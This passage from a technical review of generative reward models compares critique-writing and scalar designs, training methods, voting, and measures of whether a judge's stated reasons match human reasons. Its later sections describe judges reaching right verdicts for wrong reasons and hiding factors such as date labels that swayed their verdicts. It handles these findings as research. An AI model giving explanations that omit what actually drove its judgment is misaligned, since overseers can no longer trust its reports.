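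On RewardBench, reward models that write a critique first beat scalar models trained on the same pairs by 4.7 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.8 points at 70 billion. When the reward models picked the best of 16 responses to hard user requests, the gains in win rate were smaller, at 1.8 and 0.9 points.

The second step, training the model to score from its own critiques, was essential. Ankner and colleagues also trained models to score from the 405B model's critiques instead, although in use these models had only their own. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points for the smaller model and 3.0 for the larger. The smaller model lost more accuracy than it had gained from writing critiques, so a plain scalar model would have done better.

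The 405B model supplied both the labels and the original critiques. The scalar models learned only from the labels, while the critique-writing models also learned from the critiques, so some of their advantage may come from the extra training data.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, train a reward model on critiques written by the model it starts from, rather than by a stronger teacher. In their method, Critic-RM, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each response and includes a score from 1 to 10 in every critique. A pair stays in the training data only if the preferred response has the higher average score. The same model then either summarises the critiques or grades them and keeps the best two. The reward model trains only on writing critiques in its first pass through the data. During the second pass, the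 weight on critiques falls from 1 to 0.1 and training shifts mostly to scoring, because reward models tend to overfit when trained on scoring for more than one pass.

Yu and colleagues also trained earlier designs on the same preference pairs. Their RewardBench results, with one critique per response, were:

| Design | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
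| Scalar model given ready-made critiques | 97.6 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM with summaries | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM with the best critiques | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

More than half of Critic-RM's gain comes from safety prompts, and it shows no gain on ordinary chat. On CrossEval, which tests coding, reasoning and tool use, the average rose from 70.1 for the scalar model to 73.0 with summaries and 74.7 with the best critiques. Some of the improvement may come from the filter, which removes pairs where the model disagrees with the label. Some of those labels are presumably wrong, so removing those pairs might also improve a scalar model.

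Critique-out-Loud gained only 1.2 points in Yu and colleagues' experiment, against 5.8 in the original experiment with a model of the same size. Yu and colleagues started from a model already trained to follow instructions, while Ankner and colleagues started from one that had only been pretrained. The two experiments also used different training data, so the starting model may not be the only reason for the smaller gain.

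### Learning from right and wrong judgments

In other designs, the model states its verdict in words instead of giving a numerical score. The simplest way to train such a model is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model judges each pair and is then trained to imitate those of its judgments whose verdict matches the label. The process can then repeat with the improved model.

Three groups tried this kind of imitation and got almost nothing from it. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on UltraFeedback. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, used Qwen2-7B-Instruct and their own collections of human-labelled pairs. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to compare short stories. All three then tried a method that also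 learns from wrong judgments:

| Experiment | Before training | Imitating right judgments | Learning from right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 67.8% | 67.4% | 73.9% (DPO) |
| Ye, Li and colleagues, text creation | 53.6% | 54.6% | 72.4% (DPO) |
| Ye, Li and colleagues, mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 85.0% (DPO) |
| Raychev and colleagues, stories | 60.0% | 60.7% | 83.2% (GRPO) |

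Ye, Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to imitate judgments can learn their shared wording without learning when each judgment applies. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is right for some pairs, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is right for others. Comparing a right and a wrong judgment of the same pair trains the model to tell them apart.

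Their method, Con-J, samples eight judgments of each pair of answers and makes up to four matches between a correct judgment and an incorrect one. DPO then treats the correct judgment in each match as the preferred response and the incorrect one as the rejected response. Sometimes all eight judgments agree, leaving nothing to match, so the researchers also tell the model that a particular answer is better and ask it to explain why, once with the correct answer and once with the incorrect one. Without these hinted judgments, accuracy on text creation was only 61.3%.

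Con-J beat the better of two scalar models trained on the same data by 3.0 points on text creation, 0.5 on code and 0.2 on mathematics. Only the text creation difference was statistically significant. A version of Con-J that gave its verdict without a rationale did about as well on ordinary mathematics pairs, although rationales helped when the researchers deliberately biased the training data. Ye, Li and colleagues suggest that critiques add little on mathematics because the answers already contain step-by-step reasoning.

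Mahan and colleagues found a clearer benefit on unfamiliar prompts. Their STaR-DPO model writes a critique and then a verdict. After training on UltraFeedback, it matched scalar models on new UltraFeedback pairs, at about 74% accuracy. On RewardBench it scored 81.9%, against 78.9% for a model trained to state a verdict with no critique. The verdict-only model also beat the scalar models, so part of STaR-DPO's advantage over them comes from answering in words rather than from writing a critique.

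The contrast was larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. On new UltraInteract pairs, the scalar models scored about 94% and STaR-DPO only 90.2%. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, STaR-DPO scored 87.2% and the verdict-only model 70.8%, while the standard scalar model did worse than chance. The untrained Llama model scored 76.6% on the same questions when it wrote a critique first. Training without critiques therefore made the model worse at judging reasoning problems from other sources.

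### Rewarding only the verdict

Since 2025, most work has moved from DPO to reinforcement learning, usually GRPO with a reward for the correct verdict. This lets the model try new ways of judging throughout training instead of learning from a fixed set of samples. RM-R1 first learns to imitate stronger models' arguments, then trains with reinforcement learning. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes the Reward Reasoning Model (RRM) as needing no examples of reasoning and using more computation on complex inputs. DeepSeek-GRM scores responses individually and, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), writes the principles it scores them by. J1 uses GRPO and favors verdicts that stay the same when the two responses swap places.

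Raychev and colleagues measured how much reinforcement learning contributes. They trained small Qwen3 models to predict how a 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on readers' votes, would label pairs of Reddit stories. Imitating the reasoning of a 32B model that had not been trained for this task raised the 4B model's accuracy from 60.0% to 64.7%, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it to 83.2%. In a separate run, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 71.5% in the first 200 steps and reached 82.3% after 300, so a shorter run would have greatly understated the method's benefit.

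At all five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than models that gave only a verdict. But the verdict-only models were trained to imitate the labels rather than with reinforcement learning, so Raychev and colleagues present the result as a comparison of two complete training procedures. They also found that the more accurate judges usually produced worse policies, as scored by the 32B judge.

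To discourage position bias, they also gave each correct judgment a second point if the model's majority verdict was right in both orders of the responses. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so doubling every correct reward in a group has no effect on training. A consistency bonus can affect training only if it differs between correct judgments in the same group.

### Reasons written after the label is known

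Con-J's hints make it possible to add rationales to any existing preference dataset with little sampling, including for the pairs that the model most often misjudges. Without a hint, a model that judges a pair correctly only 5% of the time needs 20 attempts, on average, to produce one correct judgment, and that one may be a lucky guess. If the prompt includes the label, the model can produce a judgment with the right verdict on the first attempt.

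As with RDPO's rationales, the reasons in a training critique may be false even when they support the right verdict. At test time, a model trained on these critiques isn't given the label and has to produce reasons before reaching a verdict.

Mahan and colleagues tested this by training a model to imitate rationales written with the label in view. It matched STaR-DPO on new pairs from the training datasets but did worse on RewardBench than the untrained model. They suspect that the rationales were too unlike what the model would have written itself. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which GPT-4 wrote rationales without seeing the label and the researchers kept those with correct verdicts. Training on these gave 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 68.6% and 77.3% after one round of training on the Llama model's own correct judgments. Training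 on unfamiliar text can therefore do harm even when its writer had to reach the verdict without the label.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, report a much better result for rationales written from the label, though for images and not text. They call their procedure PARROT, or preference-anchored rationalization:

1. A teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, sees a request, two generated images and the label. It explains the preference on up to four aspects, such as visual quality and faithfulness to the request, with scores and a winner for each.
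2. The teacher reads the rationale again without the label and says which image is better. Only rationales that lead it back to the label remain, which is about 72% of them.
3. A student model with 8 billion parameters learns to write the remaining rationales and verdicts without seeing the label.

The procedure has a mathematical basis. If x is the request with its images, y the label and z a rationale, then

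log P(y | x) ≥ E[ log P(y | x, z) ] − KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x) ),

where P is the student and q the teacher, who knows the label. The average, written E, is over the teacher's rationales. Training tries to raise the right-hand side. The first term is high if the rationales lead to the correct verdict. The second subtracts a penalty for rationales that the student would be unlikely to write without the label. An invented reason with no basis in the images should incur a large penalty, because the student has no way to predict it.

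But the filter in step 2 checks only the first term. It removes rationales that contradict the label or leave the verdict unclear, but a rationale that gives a false reason for the right verdict can still pass. The teacher may even recover the label from the winners it wrote in step 1.

To find out what the procedure adds, Wang, Wei and colleagues trained the same student on the same amount of data by plain distillation, in which it imitates the teacher without the PARROT steps. Accuracy on tests of image generation and image editing was:

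| Model | MMRB2, generation | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, generation | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Student after plain distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| Student after PARROT | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Teacher | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |

PARROT outperforms plain distillation by 4.7 to 17.3 points, and the student model also outperforms its teacher. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the structured rationales rather than from access to a larger model.

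Human labels could explain much of the same result. On its own, the teacher disagrees with the labels in these tests on 24% to 36% of pairs, and a student that copies its verdicts also copies its mistakes. PARROT corrects those mistakes with labels from about 80,000 preference pairs. Wang, Wei and colleagues do not say that the plain version used the labels. If it did not, the experiment compares using both labels and rationales with using neither. Training the student on the labels alone would show how much the rationales add. The result does show that rationales written from the label do not always ruin performance on new tests, although they did for Mahan and colleagues.

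### What does voting over several critiques add?

A generative reward model can judge a pair many times and take the majority verdict. A model that scores a response after critiquing it can write several critiques and average the resulting scores. Both methods improve accuracy without further training.

Voting corrects only mistakes the model makes less than half the time. Suppose a model's critiques reach the right verdict 90% of the time on half of all pairs, 60% of the time on a quarter, and 30% of the time on the rest. A single critique is right 67.5% of the time. With a very large number of votes, overall accuracy rises to 75%, because the model is right on nearly all of the first three quarters of pairs, but accuracy on the last quarter falls from 30% to almost zero.

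Measured gains are smaller than in this example:

| Model | Critiques | Test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-out-Loud, 8B | up to 16 | RewardBench, reasoning only | 0.7 |
| Critique-out-Loud, 70B | up to 16 | RewardBench, reasoning only | 0.5 |
| Critic-RM with summaries | 32 | RewardBench | 0.9 |
| Critic-RM with the best critiques | 32 | RewardBench | 0.5 |
| Mahan and colleagues, trained on UltraFeedback | 32 | UltraFeedback | 1.6 |
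| Mahan and colleagues, trained on UltraFeedback | 32 | RewardBench | 3.8 |
| Mahan and colleagues, trained on UltraInteract | 32 | RewardBench | 4.9 |

Averaging several critiques helps most on reasoning questions. Ankner and colleagues found no consistent gain in the other categories or when the reward model had to choose the best of several responses. Among reasoning questions, only those with answers of one or two sentences improved steadily. With longer answers, accuracy fell once the model averaged more than eight critiques. Raychev and colleagues also got only modest gains from 5 or 16 votes, and they used a single judgment for each order of the responses when they trained policies.

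Mahan and colleagues used 32 votes for every score they report for their generative models. If the 3.8-point gain from voting applies to STaR-DPO, a single critique would score about 78% on RewardBench, slightly below the 78.9% of the model that writes no critique. STaR-DPO's advantage on RewardBench would then come from voting. After training on UltraInteract, the advantage on reasoning questions is over 16 points, which is too large for voting to explain.

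Critiques can still save computation. The 8B Critique-out-Loud model beat the 70B scalar model on chat and safety. A model's arithmetic is roughly proportional to its size times the number of tokens it reads and writes, so an 8B model that reads 500 tokens and writes 300 would do less than a fifth of the arithmetic of a 70B model that reads 500. Writing is slower than this estimate suggests because the model produces one token at a time. If the 8B model wrote 32 critiques, it would do more than twice the arithmetic of the 70B model.

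### How do generative and scalar models compare today?

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested published reward models on seven sets of preference data, several of them about creative writing. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2 and average accuracy across all seven sets. The "R1-Distill" models are the general reasoning models that reward models like RM-R1 and RRM start from.

| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | Average |
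|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | untrained judge | 30.5 | 52.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | untrained judge | 41.0 | 57.6 |
| RM-R1-7B | generative | 46.8 | 57.6 |
| RRM-7B | generative | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | scalar | 79.1 | 68.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | untrained judge | 61.5 | 66.7 |
| RM-R1-32B | generative | 72.6 | 70.4 |
| RRM-32B | generative | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| INF-ORM-70B | scalar | 80.7 | 71.8 |
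| GPT-5 | prompted judge | 83.4 | 74.6 |

Small scalar models score much higher than small generative ones. The generative models RM-R1 and RRM improve by 12.8 and 11.1 points from 7 to 32 billion parameters, whereas the 70B scalar model scores only 3.1 points higher than the best 8B one. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that generative models benefit more from size.

The base models account for most of that pattern. The untrained Qwen judge improves by 14.6 points from 7B to 32B, more than either reward model built on it does. Reward training adds 5 to 7 points to the small judge and less than 4 to the large one. The two scalar models also come from different developers with different training data, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of size. Ankner and colleagues ran a better test, with one family of models and one dataset. In their results, the benefit of a critique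 rose only from 4.7 points at 8B to 5.8 at 70B.

The choice of base model matters as much as the reward training. The untrained 8B Llama-based judge averages 57.6%, the same as RM-R1-7B, which was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. Data and training settings matter too. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a generative model from the 7B Qwen base on 164,000 pairs, rewarding only correct verdicts. It averaged 61.6%, four points more than RM-R1-7B. Small generative models do not always lose to scalar models. After reinforcement learning, the 8B Mix-GRM beat an 8B scalar model on average in its developers' own tests.

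A scalar model has the highest average in the table among reward models of up to 70 billion parameters that learned only from labels or verdicts. The 32B generative models average nearly as high at less than half its size, but they write a critique for every verdict. On RewardBench 2, they score well below even the 8B scalar model.

The most accurate judges are large general models that follow a prompt and have had no special reward training. OpenAI released GPT-5, which leads the table, in August 2025 and has since replaced it. In the Mix-GRM tests, the newer Gemini-3-Flash was also well ahead of the scalar model. These models write out their reasoning, but they are also much larger and have seen far more data, so their lead is weak evidence of how much the critique contributes.

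## When the verdict is right, are the stated reasons right too?

A reward model can pick the better response and still explain the choice badly, as the model that praised bullet points did in the presentation example. In early 2026, three groups measured how often this happens by comparing models' critiques with a human or reference rationale for the same pair. All three found it to be common, but their estimates differ widely.

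### Three measures

Rationale consistency is the share of human reasons that a model also gives. To calculate it, Wang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3 into separate points, and kept 1,000 pairs with three to seven points each. The model being tested lists its own reasons, usually five, before its verdict. Another model then scores how well these reasons cover each human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count towards only one point, so a broad complaint such as "Response A ignores the instructions" cannot match several points at once. The score for a pair is

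(sum of the match scores) / (number of human points),

and rationale consistency is the average over all pairs.

In one pair, the user asks for advertising slogans for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and adds "count limit 100". Response A contains four slogans with hashtags. Response B contains three, under a heading that specifies fewer than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B. They commented that A never mentions Tips, uses hashtags, and exceeds 100 characters, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

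OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 gave three of the four human reasons, missing only the hashtags, while o3-mini gave none. o3-mini cited B's emoji, clearly separated options and heading about the limit, but did not check the length of the slogans or mention that A omits the product name. The human point about length is open to dispute, because the slogans in A total about 65 words and break the limit only if the user meant characters.

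Wang, Liu and colleagues call o3-mini's behaviour "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that a model reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to strategic deception, in which a model behaves well during training to protect a different goal. Nothing in the slogan example suggests that o3-mini did this.

Lai and colleagues measure spurious correctness, which considers only right verdicts:

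spurious correctness = (right verdicts with mismatched reasons) / (all right verdicts).

A judge model reads a reference rationale and picks out the decisive factors, such as a factual error. It then checks whether the critique identifies them. A vague remark that one response is more detailed counts as a mismatch, and the judge gives no partial credit.

Wang, Wang and colleagues measure outcome–process inconsistency, also as a percentage of right verdicts. It counts those where Gemini 2.5 Pro judges that the reward model's critique disagrees with the human critique of the same HelpSteer3 pair. In one example, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution, and the human critique faults Response B for historical errors. The reward model also prefers Response A, but says that both are accurate and that A is better organised.

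Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on mathematics problems and found that models almost never reached a right answer by invalid reasoning. A faulty derivation is unlikely to produce the right number by luck, but a judge can easily pick the better of two responses by guessing.

### How often do the reasons fail to match?

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the best matched only about 40% of the human reasons. o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two were about equally accurate.

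Spurious correctness also separates models with similar accuracy. The table shows some of the results from Lai and colleagues, as percentages:

| Model | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
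| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 75.9 | 24.9 | 13.9 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 77.5 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| RM-R1-32B, Qwen base | 75.1 | 32.9 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| RM-R1-32B, R1-Distill base | 73.2 | 50.7 | 25.0 | 46.5 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by less than seven points across models, while spurious correctness varies tenfold. Lai and colleagues conclude that models are spuriously correct less often when they reason before answering. That holds for GPT-5, Claude and a small Qwen model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with reasoning on all three datasets. The starting model also matters a lot, since the two versions of RM-R1 differ by 18 points in spurious correctness on HelpSteer3.

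Outcome–process inconsistency and spurious correctness are both meant to measure how often a right verdict has the wrong reasons. Outcome–process inconsistency was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7B version of RM-R1. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is more than twice its spurious correctness of 12.4%, even though both come from HelpSteer3. The two groups used different reference rationales, judge models and rules for what counts as a match, so neither figure can serve as an absolute rate of bad reasoning.

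The two measures differ even more for Gemini 3 Pro, which misses the core reasons in only 5.6% of its right verdicts but recovers only about 40% of human reasons. Both figures can be true because a critique can identify the decisive flaw and omit several lesser ones. The second measure, rationale consistency, also includes pairs on which the verdict is wrong. If a model is right 78% of the time and its reasons match nothing when it is wrong, an overall score of 0.40 means it matches about half of the human reasons when it is right.

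### How reliable are the measures?

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales used to measure spurious correctness, judged whether each model's reasons matched them, and scored best itself. Its advantage is clearest on PPE, where it wrote each reference after seeing only the pair and the label. It agreed with the PPE labels on 62.7% of pairs, compared with 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it agreed, its reasons matched the references 98.4% of the time, but this comes close to measuring whether Gemini 3 Pro gives the same reasons twice.

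Gemini's familiarity with its own writing does not explain the whole ranking, because GPT-5 and Claude also have low rates. Gemini 3 Pro was again among the leaders, along with GPT-5 and o3, in the tests of rationale consistency, where the reasons came from people and a Qwen model judged the matches.

Another problem is that Gemini, which writes the reference rationales, is instructed to justify the label by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting when a pair has no important difference. A reference rationale can then cite superficial cues that the measure should penalise, and a reward model that cites them too will count as having the right reasons.

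To check Gemini's matching, Lai and colleagues asked people to assess 53 of Qwen3-14B's critiques, all with right verdicts. Gemini's decisions had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.90 against the human ones. A judge that accepted every critique would score about 0.75, assuming that F1 treats a match as the positive case, because about 60% of Qwen3-14B's right verdicts on this dataset have matching reasons. The people took the reference rationales as given, so the check did not test whether those rationales were right.

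Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then tried several automatic methods of predicting the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 45 labels correctly when it compared the main arguments of each critique with those of the human one, but only 36 when it had no human critique to refer to. The much cheaper GPT-4o mini predicted only 13 without one. Human reasons therefore make the assessment far more accurate. But even with them, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 8% of the labels wrong, so its true inconsistency could be several points above or below 26.1%.

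Rationale consistency hardly depends on which model does the matching. Scores from a Qwen model and from DeepSeek-R1 were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.98), and the ranking of models was similar on a separate set of creative-writing pairs (rank correlation 0.85). But two evaluators can agree because they follow the same strict instructions, which are to give priority to low scores and count vague descriptions as failures. A list of five reasons also cannot cover a checklist of seven points. The best models' 40% therefore partly reflects how demanding the test is, and the models' ranking is more informative than their absolute scores.

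A more basic difficulty is that several reasons can be valid. Three people assessed each of the 350 items in the creative-writing set. To get references they considered reliable, Wang, Liu and colleagues removed the 41% of items on which the three disagreed, leaving 207. Some of the disagreements may have been about which text was better, not why. On the removed items, a model could disagree with one annotator's reasons and agree with another's.

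Lai and colleagues accept that strict matching could penalise good reasons that the reference omits, but argue that this is mainly a theoretical concern because strong models from different companies rarely fail the test. If many different justifications were equally good, these models should miss the reference more often. This is some evidence for their view, but strong models may also give similar reasons because they learned from similar data, and one of these models wrote or edited all the references.

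All three measures also say little about false reasons. A model that gives three matching reasons and two invented ones has the same rationale consistency as a model whose other two reasons are true but absent from the human list. Li, Wang and colleagues go some way towards fixing this in the score they use for training. For each point that a good critique should cover, a verifier decides whether the critique matches it, omits it or gets it wrong. With m matches, u omissions and e errors, the score is

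2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Three matches and one omission give 0.86, while three matches and one error give 0.75. This score still doesn't count invented reasons about anything not on the list.

### What happens to reasons under outcome-only training?

Outcome-only training rewards only the verdict, so the stated reasons can get worse without penalty. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a model this way on HelpSteer3, its rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211. On the creative-writing set, which it had not trained on, consistency fell from 0.239 to 0.168.

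DeepSeek-R1 also checked the individual reasons for seven kinds of flaw. One-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it to the other, rose from 17.8% of reasons before training to 62.0% after. Reasons only about style and claims that a reader could not verify from the responses also became more common. Before training, most reasons included specific evidence, such as the location of an error. Afterwards, more of them were bare assertions that the code had a logical error or that one response was more detailed.

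One of their examples shows how uncertain the matching can be. A user wants a list of moves for a video game character, and one of the annotators' points is that Response B lacks a section on unique abilities. Before training, the model noted that Response A has this section, and the evaluator counted a match. After outcome-only training, the model praised Response A for including all the required sections, and the evaluator found no match. The trained model also pointed out two mistakes in Response B, "novelists" for "movelist" and "Valcia" for "Valencia", but the evaluator gave no credit for these because they were not on the annotators' list.

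GPT-5 was instructed to keep only points about problems in the HelpSteer3 checklists. A model that switches from criticising the losing response to praising the winning one will therefore tend to match fewer points, even if it is describing the same difference. But the creative-writing references include strengths as well as faults, and consistency fell more there, so the design of the HelpSteer3 checklists doesn't fully explain the decline.

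Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in a 14B model but not consistently in an 8B one. The table shows spurious correctness before and after outcome-only training, as percentages:

| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |

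The 14B model became slightly more accurate on all three tests, but its reasons matched the references less often. The 8B model's rates changed by only one or two points, and its reasons improved slightly on HelpSteer3. Two models with one training run each are too few to tell whether size explains the difference.

Wang, Wang and colleagues describe similar generic language in a model they trained only on verdicts. Its critiques used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for a model whose training also rewarded agreement with human critiques. The first model relied more on words like "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", while the second relied more on words like "unusable" and "incorrect". The comparison is between two trained models, not one model before and after training, so part of the gap may come from words the second model gained rather than words the first one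 lost.

A model can give vaguer reasons without judging worse. In the experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the outcome-only model chose the right response during training almost as often as a model that also had to give the right reasons. They believe it relied on simpler cues that happened to work. But it may have used the same evidence as before and stopped writing it down, since its reward did not depend on the text.

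### Do the written reasons cause the verdict?

A critique can name a real factual error even if the verdict depended on length, so agreement with human reasons does not show that the stated reasons produced the verdict.

Even a critique written before the verdict may not determine it. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for matching human reasons, not for its verdicts, the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

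Researchers can test what causes a verdict by changing something irrelevant and seeing whether the verdict changes. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judge models on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. They attached invented labels to the responses in each pair, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels.

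On the factual pairs, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when that response carried the newer date than when it carried the older one. On the creative pairs, the difference was 16 points for GPT-4o and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. The dates never appeared in either model's reasons. On the factual pairs, they appeared in 46% of Gemma-3-27B's reasons and 57% of Qwen3-235B's, but still shifted the two models' choices by 37 and 32 points. On the creative pairs, the dates appeared in 0% and 5% of these models' reasons and shifted their choices by about 30 points. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), also found that date and source labels sway verdicts and that judges often leave them out of their explanations.

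Source labels had smaller effects. GPT-4o, for example, favoured factual answers labelled as human over those labelled as machine-written by only 6 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs. The effects of dates are mostly too large to be chance, and they show that a judge's stated reasons can omit a factor that changed its verdict.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) used pairs of summaries with almost no difference in quality. A language model wrote two versions of each summary. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. Five judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then compared the versions under several conditions: without labels, with one version labelled as coming from a language model and the other from an older summarising program, with those labels swapped, and with meaningless badges.

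Without labels, Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary 540 times out of 1,000. When the first summary carried the language-model label, Gemma chose it every time. The other four judges shifted in the same direction, by 29 to 49 points. The published figures for swapped labels conflict. In one table, Gemma chose the first summary 800 times, more often than without labels, but another table shows a shift of 24 points towards the second.

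Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed when labels appeared, even when the verdict stayed the same. They measured the change on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means identical and 0.5 is the distance between unrelated texts, and found distances of 0.75 to 0.81. Those values would make two explanations of the same verdict less alike than unrelated texts, which is implausible. When they padded one summary with extra words instead of adding labels, the distances were a more plausible 0.08 to 0.28. The explanations probably did change, but the size of the change is uncertain. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they describe resistance to irrelevant labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

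In both experiments, the judge by default gave its verdict before its explanation, as JudgeLM does, so the results apply less directly to reward models that write a critique first. The judges are also small or old by current standards.

Tapwal and colleagues tested a procedure in which the judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quotes the passages that support them, and then scores the summaries from the notes alone. With this procedure, the language-model label shifted verdicts by at most one point towards the summary that carried it, and without labels the judges called 82% to 94% of pairs ties. When judges were only told to consider the four criteria and still gave the verdict before the explanation, the label swayed them more than it did under the standard prompt. The contrast suggests that evidence written before a verdict can influence it. But the procedure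 also split the task into steps and required scores, so the order of writing may not be the only cause.

A more direct test would change the critique itself, for example by stopping the reward model partway through or inserting a mistake, and check whether the verdict changes. Researchers already use tests like these on the step-by-step reasoning of language models, but *CRoS* (2026) shows that the results can mislead. It added one sentence revealing the answer and left all the original reasoning in place. Depending on where that sentence appeared, the score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 on the stopping test and from 0.36 to 0.54 on the inserted-mistake test. Both scores therefore depend on where the answer appears in the text, as well as on whether the model relies on its reasoning.

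Other studies examine the judge's internal activations. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) finds that activations recorded in four judges just before the verdict predict whether it will change when the two responses swap places, but this does not show that the activations cause the change. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) alters the activations of 41 open judges and shows that this can change their verdicts. It does not claim to show that a judge normally uses the same signal to decide. A signal just before the verdict also does not rule out a role for the critique, because a judge that writes its critique first has already processed it by then.

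## What is gained by training reward models to match human reasons?

Because outcome-only training can make a reward model's reasons worse, four research groups in 2026 tried rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict. In each group's own tests, this raised average accuracy over outcome-only training by 0.2 to 6 percentage points, and the resulting reward models produced better policies. But when one of the groups reran two of the other groups' methods in October 2026, neither clearly beat outcome-only training.

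### Four reward formulas

A wrong verdict earns 0 under all four formulas. They differ in how they treat the reasons behind a right one.

Reward modeling from natural language human feedback (RM-NLHF) adds a fixed bonus to the reward for a correct verdict when the model's critique is similar enough to the human one. Wang, Wang and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to pick out the core arguments in each critique, then compute the F1 score between the two sets. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1 + λ if F1 is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

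Wang, Liu and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, multiply correctness (1 or 0) by average precision, a measure from information retrieval that gives more weight to matches near the top of a list. At each rank with a match, they calculate the share of reasons up to that rank that match, then add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons.

R-Align gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and a second model classifies the critique as capturing the decisive reasons in the reference, and 0 otherwise.

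EnGRICH gives a correct verdict a reward of 1 + 0.5q, where q is the keypoint score described earlier. That score is 2m / (2m + u + 2e) for m matches, u omissions and e errors.

Suppose a reward model judges a comparison correctly and lists five reasons. The annotators gave four, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them.

- Under RM-NLHF, precision is 2/5 and recall 2/4, so F1 is 0.44. That is below the threshold, and the reward is 1.
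- Under the Qwen team's formula, the shares are 1/1 at the first rank and 2/3 at the third, so the reward is (1 + 0.67) / 4, or 0.42.
- Under R-Align, the reward is 1 if the two matches include everything decisive and 0 if they don't.
- Under EnGRICH, if the keypoints are the same four human reasons and the model omits the other two, q is 4/6 and the reward is 1.33. If it misstates both instead, q is 4/8 and the reward is 1.25.

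| Method | This case | Right verdict, no reasons match | Right verdict, perfect reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| Rationale consistency (Qwen team) | 0.42 | 0 | 1 |
| R-Align | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
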